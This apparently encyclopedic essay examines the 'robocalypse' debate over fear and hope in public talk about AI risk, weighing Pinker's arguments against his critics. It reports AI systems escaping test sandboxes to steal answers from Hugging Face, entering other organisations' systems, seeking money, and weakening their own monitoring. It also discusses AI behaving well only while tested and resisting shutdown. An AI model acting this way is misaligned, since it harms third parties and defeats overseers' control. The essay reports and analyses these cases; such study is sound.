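# The "robocalypse" dispute: fear and hope in public discussion of AI risk

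## What "robocalypse" means and what the dispute is about

The "robocalypse" dispute is over how to talk to the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). "Robocalypse", sometimes "Robopocalypse", is a half-joking word for a disaster in which AI or robots subjugate or destroy humanity. Some writers on the subject think the public needs to be warned in frightening terms, including the risk of extinction, because milder language doesn't move readers. Others think frightening language misleads people or wears them out, and that writers would do better to describe the good AI could bring and how to achieve it safely.

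Two announcements from September 2026 show the difference. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he added that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

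Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei began with the diseases AI might cure in the next five to ten years, a father who died of an illness that became curable soon afterwards, and an early cancer that Amodei survived. He then described the dangers, including loss of control over AI systems, and demanded that companies slow the rate at which they improve their models. Coxon had opened with everybody's death, but he and Amodei feared much the same thing, AI that speeds up its own development faster than people can learn to control it. Their remedies were also similar, since Coxon had suggested a pause.

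### Where the word comes from

Daniel H. Wilson, a novelist with a doctorate in robotics, published *Robopocalypse* in 2011. In the novel, an AI called Archos turns the world's networked machines on their owners. Driverless cars hunt pedestrians, lifts drop their passengers, and the survivors organise a resistance. Wilson had already written a deadpan guide to surviving a robot rebellion, published in 2005. Hollywood tried for more than a decade to film the novel, without success. In November 2026, the director Ron Howard and the screenwriter Akiva Goldsman announced a television series, and Howard called Wilson's imagined future "startling and increasingly plausible". Jeff Spry (2026) joked about "our eventual robot overlords" in his report on the announcement, *NYT bestseller 'Robopocalypse' is getting a TV series*.

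The psychologist Steven Pinker used the word in 2018 in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker called climate change and nuclear war serious problems that people can solve, but found other scenarios "more dubious", including the subjugation of humanity by AI. He wrote that people sometimes called this the Robopocalypse and that it was "commonly illustrated with stills from the Terminator movies". He went on to argue that high intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, but the name had already made the danger seem less credible by reminding readers of films. Pinker also used the word more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. He treated the worry that an AI without malice might carry out a badly chosen goal too literally as a separate scenario.

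A year earlier, the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons had used the shorter form in *Robocalypse Now* (2017) for an economic threat rather than killer robots. They meant a future in which machines take over so many tasks that labour loses its value and workers sink into poverty. In a footnote they explained the word as "Short for the robotic apocalypse, of course." They then looked for signs of that future in data on 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007.

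Autor and Salomons first compared whole countries and found that employment generally grew as productivity rose. They then compared the yearly growth of employment in each industry with the yearly growth of its output per worker. Jobs would fall one for one as productivity rose if the economy held only a fixed amount of work, and would grow if better and cheaper products raised demand enough. Employment in the industry fell, but by less than one for one. Autor and Salomons next added the productivity growth of all the other industries in the same country and found that it raised employment, because when one industry becomes more productive, incomes and spending rise, and the rest of the economy hires. Those gains more than made up for the losses, but the net increase in employment was only a few percentage points over more than three decades, and population growth mattered far more. Productivity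 growth did change who got the jobs, since workers moved out of manufacturing and into services, which employ many people at the top and bottom of the skill range and fewer in the middle.

The robocalypse of the title had not happened, at least by 2007, but Autor and Salomons warned that past data could not rule out a worse outcome later. In the slides for their talk at a European Central Bank conference, *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?* (2017), they put "Robocalypse Now?" in quotation marks and placed it at the end of two centuries of similar worry. Their list runs from the Luddites, who smashed textile machines, to a commission that President Lyndon Johnson set up in 1964, and ends with "Right now!"

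Pinker and the two economists similarly used "robocalypse" as a lurid name for a scenario they then gave reasons to doubt. The word suits this use because a writer can use it both to alarm readers and to mock the alarm. M.G. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, borrowed a title and a picture from *Terminator 2* for a column on the latest extinction warnings, and answered the question of whether humanity is finished with "maybe!" and "maybe not". The column was half a joke, but it also carried the warning to people who might have skipped a solemn one.

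Others treat the likeness to fiction as a reason to dismiss the fear. The technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, agreed with readers who thought Coxon's fear sounded like a science-fiction blockbuster, and advised caution towards the whole industry's warnings. Amodei, who is himself worried about AI, had made a related complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), blaming a political backlash partly on people who had described AI risk in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that such labels lower the standing of anyone who speaks plainly about the danger. Mowshowitz seems right on this narrow point, because a screenwriter having imagined something is no evidence about whether engineers will build it. Marx's distrust of the industry's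 motives is a better kind of argument, but it is awkward to apply to Coxon, who told the news site Axios that he had left before any of his shares in Anthropic vested.

### The terms of the argument

Researchers who study persuasion call the angle from which a message presents an issue a *frame*. A frame makes some aspects of the issue prominent and leaves others out. Coxon's frame was a gamble with other people's lives, and Amodei's was medical and economic benefits that haste could spoil. A *fear appeal* tries to persuade by describing a threat and what it could do to the audience. A *hope appeal* tries to persuade by describing a good outcome and a way to reach it. Without a way to reach the outcome, a cheerful message is only reassurance. For example, in *The death of humanity*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) promised "the most magical age in human history" and said humanity's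 death "is not coming", which gives readers who believe him nothing in particular to do about the danger.

*Efficacy* is the belief that a proposed response would work and that one can carry it out. A reader of Coxon's thread might well agree that a pause would help but have no way to bring one about. Coxon ended by appealing to AI researchers, who can at least refuse to do the work.

*Existential risk* means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some writers use the term only for extinction and use *catastrophic risk* for lesser disasters, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon that kills a great many people. *Present-day harms* are the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud, misinformation or harm to vulnerable users.

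### Four ways to serve the public

Someone who claims that fear or hope "better serves" the public may be judging messages by their accuracy, the attention they get, the action they prompt, or the soundness of the discussion that follows. Messages often do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

A message about AI risk can attract attention without being accurate. An accurate message gives a fair account of what the evidence supports, including how likely a harm is and how soon it might come. Attention means how many people notice a message, remember it and pass it on. In 2023 many scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), in *VET*, notes that some signatories may have meant only that the risk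 was above zero, perhaps over a very long period. Headlines suggested that the signatories thought the end might be near. Those headlines spread widely but gave a poor account of what any such signatories believed.

Attention does not guarantee action either, meaning a change in what people, companies or governments do. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million people. Alberto judged that safety worries had gone mainstream in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay written soon afterwards. President Trump still refused a slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

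Companies moved a little further than governments. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as Anthropic had just done. It would be rash to credit the essay's hopeful opening for this promise, since Coxon's thread was already four days old and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the question for weeks, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026).

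A true message can also fail to motivate people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children mobilised people most. If extinction is a real possibility, an accurate warning about it may therefore motivate the fewest people. Messages that do motivate people can also lead some of them to do harm. In early 2026 someone attacked Altman's home and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Morris cites the case as an extreme example of what stories of doom might inspire.

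Soundness is the hardest of the four to measure. Discussion is sound when people who disagree can keep weighing each other's claims on their merits, state their uncertainty, and describe each other fairly. The news site Zeteo made a decent attempt at this that September, when it ran an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real, and followed it the next day with the one by Marx, who doubts it. Only paying subscribers could read both in full, so the pairing was good for discussion but lost much of the attention it could have drawn.

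### Tone, distance and power

Even people who have agreed on a yardstick can misunderstand each other, because they tend to mix "fear against hope" with the separate questions of whether the harm is near or distant and how powerful a writer thinks AI is or will become.

Morris built the VET framework to separate some of these issues. The letters stand for valence (how good or bad AI seems to the writer), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast the technology, its adoption and its effects will advance). Most American talk of AI falls into four familiar stories when sorted this way.

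| Story | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Hype and doom differ only in whether the outcome is good or bad. Both depend on AI becoming enormously capable, and soon, which helps explain why the same people appear in both camps. Morris classifies essays by Altman and Amodei as hype, but both men also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Amodei's essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he copied from *Machines of Loving Grace*, his earlier essay on the benefits.

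Denial combines pessimism about AI with a low estimate of its power. Morris's main example is *The AI Con*, in which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as "synthetic text-extruding machines" and warn of the damage when institutions rely on them anyway. Despite their pessimism, Bender and Hanna reject the robocalypse. Normalcy, the view that AI will spread over decades as electricity did, is the least emotional of the four stories, but Morris still faults it for leaving people unprepared for fast change.

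The framework sorts stories by valence, a judgement about AI, which does not determine the tone a writer takes with readers. A writer who thinks the risks are grave may still choose to sound hopeful, as Amodei did. The framework also cannot settle which story is true. Morris, unlike Coxon, treats the events that doom writers describe as extremely improbable.

VET also has no column for how distant a harm is. When the University of Zurich introduced experiments by its political scientists, it contrasted "theoretical long-term risks", such as a threat to human survival, with immediate concerns such as prejudice and disinformation. Many writers make the same distinction, but calling a risk "long-term" is a forecast, and Coxon's forecast was the end of the decade. The distinction between harms that have already happened and harms that have not is firmer. A writer can be frightening about either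 kind. The messages about jobs and children in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* were also warnings, and they did better than messages about extinction. That is evidence for talking about closer and more familiar dangers, but it doesn't show whether hope would have done better than fear.

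## Whether the word describes the danger accurately

Pinker argued that people who fear a robocalypse misunderstand intelligence. As he described them in Popular Science, they think of it as a potion that animals have a little of, humans more, and a future AI more still. They reason that humans used their share to domesticate or exterminate other animals, so a machine with a bigger share would do the same to humans, and nobody could stop it because it could use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Pinker thought this about as sensible as fearing that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will one day carry off cattle.

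If he was right, the robocalypse is a fantasy, and a warning about it is inaccurate whatever its tone. Most of his reasons don't depend on how good AI was in 2018, so even someone who thinks he badly misjudged the technology should still answer them.

### Intelligence and motives

Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection is competitive, and it left people with a taste for beating rivals and hoarding resources. Pinker saw no reason why an AI designed by engineers should share that taste. It might just as well resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for humans to eat. The introduction to his later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept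 of intelligence".

Many researchers who fear AI agree that intelligence and goals are separate. Their *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They worry about *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. For example, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems will prove more of them with more computers, and none once it is switched off. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and avoid shutdown, even though it has no desire to rule anyone. In a 2022 exchange, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker mocked the idea of an "alpha-male lust for domination", and readers replied that he had missed this argument.

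Pinker's critics had a point, since nothing in the theorem example depends on testosterone. But an AI could have a reason to seize computers without trying to do so. A chess program would also play better on more hardware, and none has tried to acquire any. An AI's behaviour depends on how persistently it pursues its goal, how far ahead it plans and what else it cares about. The trend favours the critics, because developers are training models to pursue goals with determination, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* points out.

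The contrast between evolved brains and designed machines has also become less convincing. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of human text and then adjust it until its answers score well, rather than writing its goals by hand, and they can't be sure which motives they have encouraged. In his interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk mentioned the possibility that models may learn how an AI is supposed to behave from the large amount of science fiction in their training text about AI taking over the world.

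### How far intelligence reaches

Pinker also denied that intelligence is a general power over the world. He described a mind as a collection of tools for particular problems, so a computer might simulate the climate but be unable to charm a mate. He argued that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, and that a faster processor doesn't speed up the rest of the world. Borrowing an objection from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, he added that an AI with a design for a better chip would still need a factory, materials and energy to make it. He concluded that without human cooperation, the AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

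The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered this in his 2018 *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. He granted that minds contain special-purpose tools but thought that general problem-solving ability plainly existed as well. Isaac Newton had more of it than most people, who have more of it than a chicken. Newton's brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food available to his ancestors, so it was probably far from the limits set by physics.

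To address physical constraints, Aaronson imagined a mammoth dismissing the first humans as clever but much smaller and weaker than itself. The mammoth would have been right for a long time, since Aaronson estimated that the human takeover lasted between ten thousand and a million years. His example is therefore better evidence that intelligence eventually brings power than that it allows a sudden coup. Aaronson also didn't consider AI the most pressing danger, and he expected more ordinary disasters to arrive sooner.

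*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, describes a faster case, in which Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire with a small force by choosing the moment, terrorising opponents and recruiting peoples the Aztecs had subjugated. The case is relevant to the brain in a vat because an AI that needs human hands might persuade, pay or frighten people into helping it. But Cortés, unlike such an AI, arrived with soldiers, and we can't infer from one successful conquest how often such attempts succeed.

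The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a more empirical reply after Pinker declined a public debate in September 2026. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models and noted that the versions that translate better also write better sonnets and make better forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. He cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a given test. He also recalled a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because things can be big in many different ways, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

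Alexander wins the argument about whether "more intelligent" means anything. He accepts that today's models are uneven and that improvement will level off eventually, but sees no reason for it to level off just below human ability. However, the general factor measures performance on tests, and is little guide to how quickly a machine that excels at them could build a chip factory or defeat an army. Pinker's point that physical processes are slow is still a reason to doubt an overnight takeover, but a weaker reason to doubt one that takes years, or one in which people build the factories for their own purposes.

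### Paperclips and tests

In some of the best-known warnings, the AI isn't hostile. An AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town to do so, and another told to make paperclips turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Pinker called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but careless enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also depend on an AI that can rearrange atoms or rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant. He argued that intelligence includes the ability to weigh conflicting goals and understand what a speaker intends.

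Pinker was right that a very capable AI would understand the request. Any current chatbot can explain that a person who asks for paperclips doesn't want to be turned into them. But an AI can understand what people want and still pursue something else, just as a tax evader may know the law better than someone who obeys it. Aaronson noticed that Pinker's own argument about motives makes this possible. If intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve one that looks insane to us, and many clever people have pursued base or bizarre goals.

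Pinker could reply that the ability to balance goals is part of intelligence, while the goals themselves come from the designers. I think this is the most defensible version of his view, but the designers still have to get the intended goals into the machine. Researchers call this the *alignment problem*, which the paperclip story was supposed to illustrate. The journalist Jesse Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people use the story to show that a machine needn't be malicious to kill everyone. The story deserves much of Pinker's ridicule if it is taken as a forecast.

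Pinker's last argument was that developers improve a technology gradually, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety, as engineers ordinarily do. He quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers call their work building bridges, not building "bridges that don't fall down". Pinker advised anyone who imagined a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off not to build one.

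A test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and an AI may behave differently after release, when it meets new situations or has more to gain from misbehaving. Unlike a bridge, which carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI may also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes a scenario of this kind from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, cures most diseases, and only later kills almost everyone.

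Aircraft and cars became safer in roughly the way Pinker describes, but engineers could learn from each crash because other people were still alive to investigate it. The advice not to build a dangerous machine is also less reassuring than it sounds. Aaronson replied that people had built nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that anyone could copy a dangerous AI far more easily than a bomb.

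### The quarrel with Torres

Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, went through Pinker's chapter on the subject almost sentence by sentence and accused him of misusing quotations and attacking straw men. In January 2019, Torres repeated the charges in the online magazine Salon. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who considered the article a hit piece, asked Pinker for a response and published it on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

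One complaint was that Pinker had quoted the writer Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", although Zencey believed that an apocalypse might be coming. Pinker answered that he had borrowed an apt saying and had never claimed that Zencey agreed with him. Zencey had told Pinker that the seductiveness of such thinking "doesn't make it wrong". Pinker made the same defence of quoting a line from The New York Times about humanity being "screwed", which he had used ironically to introduce fatalism.

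That defence is reasonable for quoting a well-turned phrase, but not for including Russell in a list of AI researchers who dismissed the threat, as Pinker did. Torres objected that Russell worries about badly designed AI. Pinker replied that the same article by Russell gave five reasons for optimism. He accused Russell of imagining a machine without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them, and added that even his own food processor has a safety guard. That may be true, but a person who thinks a danger is manageable hasn't dismissed it. Pinker could have quoted Russell's remark about bridges without putting him on the list.

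The charge that Pinker attacked straw men is partly fair. Torres complained that Pinker had presented the worriers as pessimists, although many of them expect technology to abolish disease and ageing if humanity survives long enough. Pinker dismissed this by saying that his book doesn't weigh apocalyptic science fiction against the utopian kind. He also suggested that Torres was protecting a career built on AI risk, which doesn't address the criticism.

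In the second part of the critique, *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, Torres wrongly saw a contradiction between Pinker's claim that doom talk breeds fatalism and his remark that emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. The claims are compatible, because a warning can be both true and discouraging. Pinker's chapter could also be right about AI even if it is full of careless quotations.

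### The premises of 2018 and the record of 2026

Pinker mixed claims about the nature of intelligence with claims about the state of the field, and many of his claims about the field are now out of date. In *Popular Science* he wrote that he knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. He said such a project would be "commercially dubious" and called the concept "barely coherent". In *Tech Prophecy* he added that AI succeeded only at tasks that required no stepwise or abstract reasoning. He also observed that no existing program had "made a move" towards taking over the lab or enslaving its programmers.

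AI companies now pursue general AI openly, and investors have put enormous sums into them. Amodei's company intends to build what he calls "powerful AI". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has voiced concern about losing control of AI, but says OpenAI is pursuing *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, Pachocki considers this the only way to stay at the frontier of research. As for abstract reasoning, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 2026.

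Expert opinion has also shifted, or at least it no longer supports Pinker as much as he thought. He wrote that most AI experts weren't losing sleep over the threat. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Someone who answers 10% still thinks the disaster is unlikely, and may not worry about it, but hasn't dismissed it as a misunderstanding of what intelligence means.

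The remark about programs that had never made a move needs qualifying. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected an attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had removed their usual guardrails. The models broke out and stole the answers to the test from Hugging Face. No one had told them to, the Center for AI Safety reports, and they were loose for several days before OpenAI realised. Singal adds that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

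Anthropic then checked its own records and found that several Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. One of the models had tried to access money without permission. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a government agency in June, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* calls the first known case of its kind. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour.

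These cases are good evidence for two of the replies to Pinker. The models in the Hugging Face case had no apparent wish to dominate anyone. They broke into a company because its computers held something useful for their task, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. The engineers were testing their product, as Pinker expected, but they lost control of the test itself. It would be odd to call this a simple misunderstanding, since a student who steals the answer sheet usually knows what the examiner wanted.

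The incidents are poor evidence of an attempted takeover. The models were trying to get test answers, and the known damage seems to have been limited. The reports don't show a plan to hold on to power, let alone the ability to resist a determined effort to shut the models down. The Hugging Face case is also an uncertain guide to what OpenAI's released products would do, because guardrails were missing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers the risk from current models low but puts the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10%, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The incidents can't confirm that number, but they make it harder to say that an AI would stay where its makers put it.

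Jerry Kaplan, the AI expert whom Mounk interviewed, thinks highly of AI's abilities and suggests we may already have something like general AI. But he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, and he blames the entertainment industry for the fear. His comparison leaves out that companies are spending billions to develop AI and that some AI systems have already broken into Hugging Face. Kaplan could still fairly ask how stolen test answers would lead to human extinction, and the answer relies on a forecast about systems that don't yet exist.

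### What Pinker thinks now

Pinker has changed his mind about the technology more than about doom. In 2022 he was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, as Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. In 2023 he described discussions of the existential threat as "unmoored" from biology, psychology and real AI, in a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. He objected that people who fear AI start from a few assumptions and add one dubious step after another. That is a fair warning about long arguments, since ten steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, are all true only about 35% of the time. It applies less well to the short argument that people may build something more powerful than themselves and fail to control it.

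Alexander's challenge in September 2026 drew a longer statement from Pinker, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In it, he declined to debate as a spectator sport and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip scenario. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家* that Pinker admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, legal accountability and human control.

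On 18 November Pinker signed a statement against Anthropic organised by the Center for AI Safety. The same organisation was behind the 2023 extinction statement, but the new text is about a company's conduct, so signing it does not necessarily mean he has changed his mind about the danger. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control" while racing to build it first. It ends by saying that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), lists Pinker among the signers and notes that the letter is not a technical test of the company's models.

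More than 1,000 people had signed within days, by the organisers' count in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that they included both advocates of a slowdown and people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have meant the same thing about doom. A person can sign because Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings, without believing the warnings. Still, Pinker's signature is hard to reconcile with his position in 2018, when he knew of nobody trying to build such a machine.

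Five days later Pinker published his new essay, which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and opens with the extinction scene from *AI 2027*. He jokes that 2027, the year its writers had thought most likely, was about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because in the passage he quotes the AI doesn't kill everyone until mid-2030.

### The likeness to *Terminator*

Many people who fear AI dislike the *Terminator* stills as much as Pinker does. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in a 2021 podcast that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, which Piper remembered as being about robots that come to hate humanity and shoot everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, has complained about journalists who illustrate every article with a Terminator.

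In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer skluug collected these denials and argued that they are mistaken about the film. Skynet, the military AI that starts the war, doesn't hate anyone. In the first film, it decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. This is a fairly clear case of instrumental convergence, since Skynet attacks to avoid being shut down. The killing machine that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays has no emotions, so it isn't evidence of hatred either.

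Other parts of the comparison come out differently.

| Element | In the films | In researchers' warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Skynet sees people as a threat to its survival | An AI needs no hatred, only a goal that people obstruct |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes "self aware" just before the war | An AI needs certain abilities, whether or not it has experiences |
| Bodies | Humanoid machines hunt survivors | Software acts through networks, people and existing equipment |
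| War | A sudden attack begins a long, fairly even fight | Control may slip away suddenly or over years, and a superintelligence would leave little chance of a fair fight |

Consciousness is the most misleading thing the word suggests. In the second Terminator film, Skynet becomes conscious moments before it rebels, as though one caused the other. But the agents that entered Hugging Face did so whether or not they felt anything, and a company whose data has been stolen doesn't need to know whether they did. Powerful AI could also do a great deal of harm without a robot body. Amodei defines it by what it can do through text, video, a mouse and a keyboard, as a person working from home would.

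The film's armed machines look more like something armies already use. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that AI systems in military technology are already used to kill people. Human commanders use those systems, so the danger is serious but different from that of a machine that turns on its makers.

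The warnings also differ on whether there would be a war. In *AI 2027*, the AI secretly spreads biological weapons and triggers them, most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. That scenario resembles the plot of a film. Other researchers expect people to lose influence gradually, with no outbreak of war, as AI takes over work in companies and governments.

skluug concedes much of this. The time travel is absurd, the humans in the film stand far too good a chance, and some researchers expect a different kind of catastrophe. But people who ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator* aren't asking about time travel. They want to know whether machines might really exterminate humanity, and a writer who believes so should answer yes. skluug suspects that the usual denial comes from a fear of sounding silly. It also backfires when the writer says "it's not like *Terminator*"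 and goes on to describe an AI killing everyone.

I think skluug is right about that question, and the denial misleads when it suggests that no serious researcher fears extermination. "Yes, like *Terminator*" is still incomplete, because it gives listeners a poor idea of what to watch for. The break-in at Hugging Face involved no robots or declaration of war, and the company that had built the intruders learned of it from Hugging Face.

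## Arguments about what alarm and hope do to public discussion

Many arguments for and against alarm are about how audiences react to warnings, and don't depend on whether AI will turn on anyone. A warning can do harm by making people give up even if it is accurate, and may do some good by making them careful even if it is exaggerated. Researchers can test claims about these reactions, but writers on both sides tend to argue about them together with the question of what someone who fears a disaster owes the public, which researchers can't test.

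### Fatalism

Pinker thinks the greatest danger of alarm is fatalism. In an essay for The Globe and Mail, adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that reasonable people who hear repeated predictions of disaster will conclude that humanity is finished and see no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons. He complained that few writers on technological risk give much thought to the psychological effects of this "drumbeat of doom".

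As evidence, he cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. A majority of respondents who believed our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, with the outlook so bleak, people should focus on themselves and their loved ones.

Randle and Eckersley (2015) reported the full results in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*. They asked 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia how likely it was that our way of life would end, or that humans would die out, within 100 years. They then asked for opinions on six statements, three of which bear on Pinker's argument. The table shows the percentage who agreed. In it, "expect" means putting the chance at 50% or more.

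| Statement | Expect our way of life to end | Don't | Expect extinction | Don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 52% | 42% | 60% | 44% |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 79% | 77% | 77% | 78% |

Pinker correctly reported that 52% of people who expected our way of life to end agreed with a statement about looking after their families, but so did 42% of the more confident people. In the gloomier group, 79% wanted to transform the way we live. Since the two figures for that group add up to 131%, at least 31% of its members agreed with both statements, and evidently didn't see looking after their families as an alternative to changing the world. Pinker summed up the fatalist's attitude as "Eat, drink and be merry",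 but the statement closest to it was slightly less popular in the gloomier group than among the more confident people.

The extinction columns fit Pinker's argument better, with a gap of 16 points on the first statement. But that statement begins with the claim that the future looks grim, so pessimists would tend to agree with it whether or not they had become more selfish. Randle and Eckersley also surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't tell whether warnings had changed anyone. In their article *Many fear the worst for humanity*, they wrote that people's fears could at best drive a much greater effort against global threats, and at worst erode faith in society.

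In the second part of *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, Torres, Pinker's most persistent critic, quoted the survey without raising these objections. Torres instead disputed the idea, which Pinker had taken from the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, that "collapse anxiety" makes Americans unhappy, and could find no data to support it. Torres also argued that fear can motivate people, citing the worry about the future that had led Torres to study existential risk. That example is weak evidence, because people who responded to the same worry by giving up are unlikely to write critiques like this one.

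*A Detailed Critique of One Section* makes a more useful comparison in its first part. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had written that civilisation's odds of surviving the century might be no better than even unless it changed course. Torres likened Rees to a doctor who tells a patient they have a 50% chance of dying unless they change their habits. A fatalistic doctor would say the patient is dying anyway. Pinker's argument works against the fatalistic doctor, but a patient who can't see how to change may hear a warning like Rees's as fatalistic too. Experimenters could test this by giving one group a warning alone and another group the same warning with a remedy, then comparing what the groups do.

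### Distraction and the companies' interests

In June 2023, about four weeks after the extinction statement, the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Nature's editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, and that this competition brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought doomsday talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, told them that the industry's open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

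A group of academic ethicists made a similar complaint, according to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. They accused technology leaders of monopolising the discussion with talk of calamities, and blamed the reporters who invite them to do so. Pinker had argued in 2018 that humanity has limited resources, brainpower and capacity for anxiety. He thought that people who can picture two disasters equally well may treat them as equally likely, and so worry no more about a real hazard than about a science-fiction plot. He wanted to protect attention to climate change and nuclear war, while Nature's editors were concerned about the harm AI already does.

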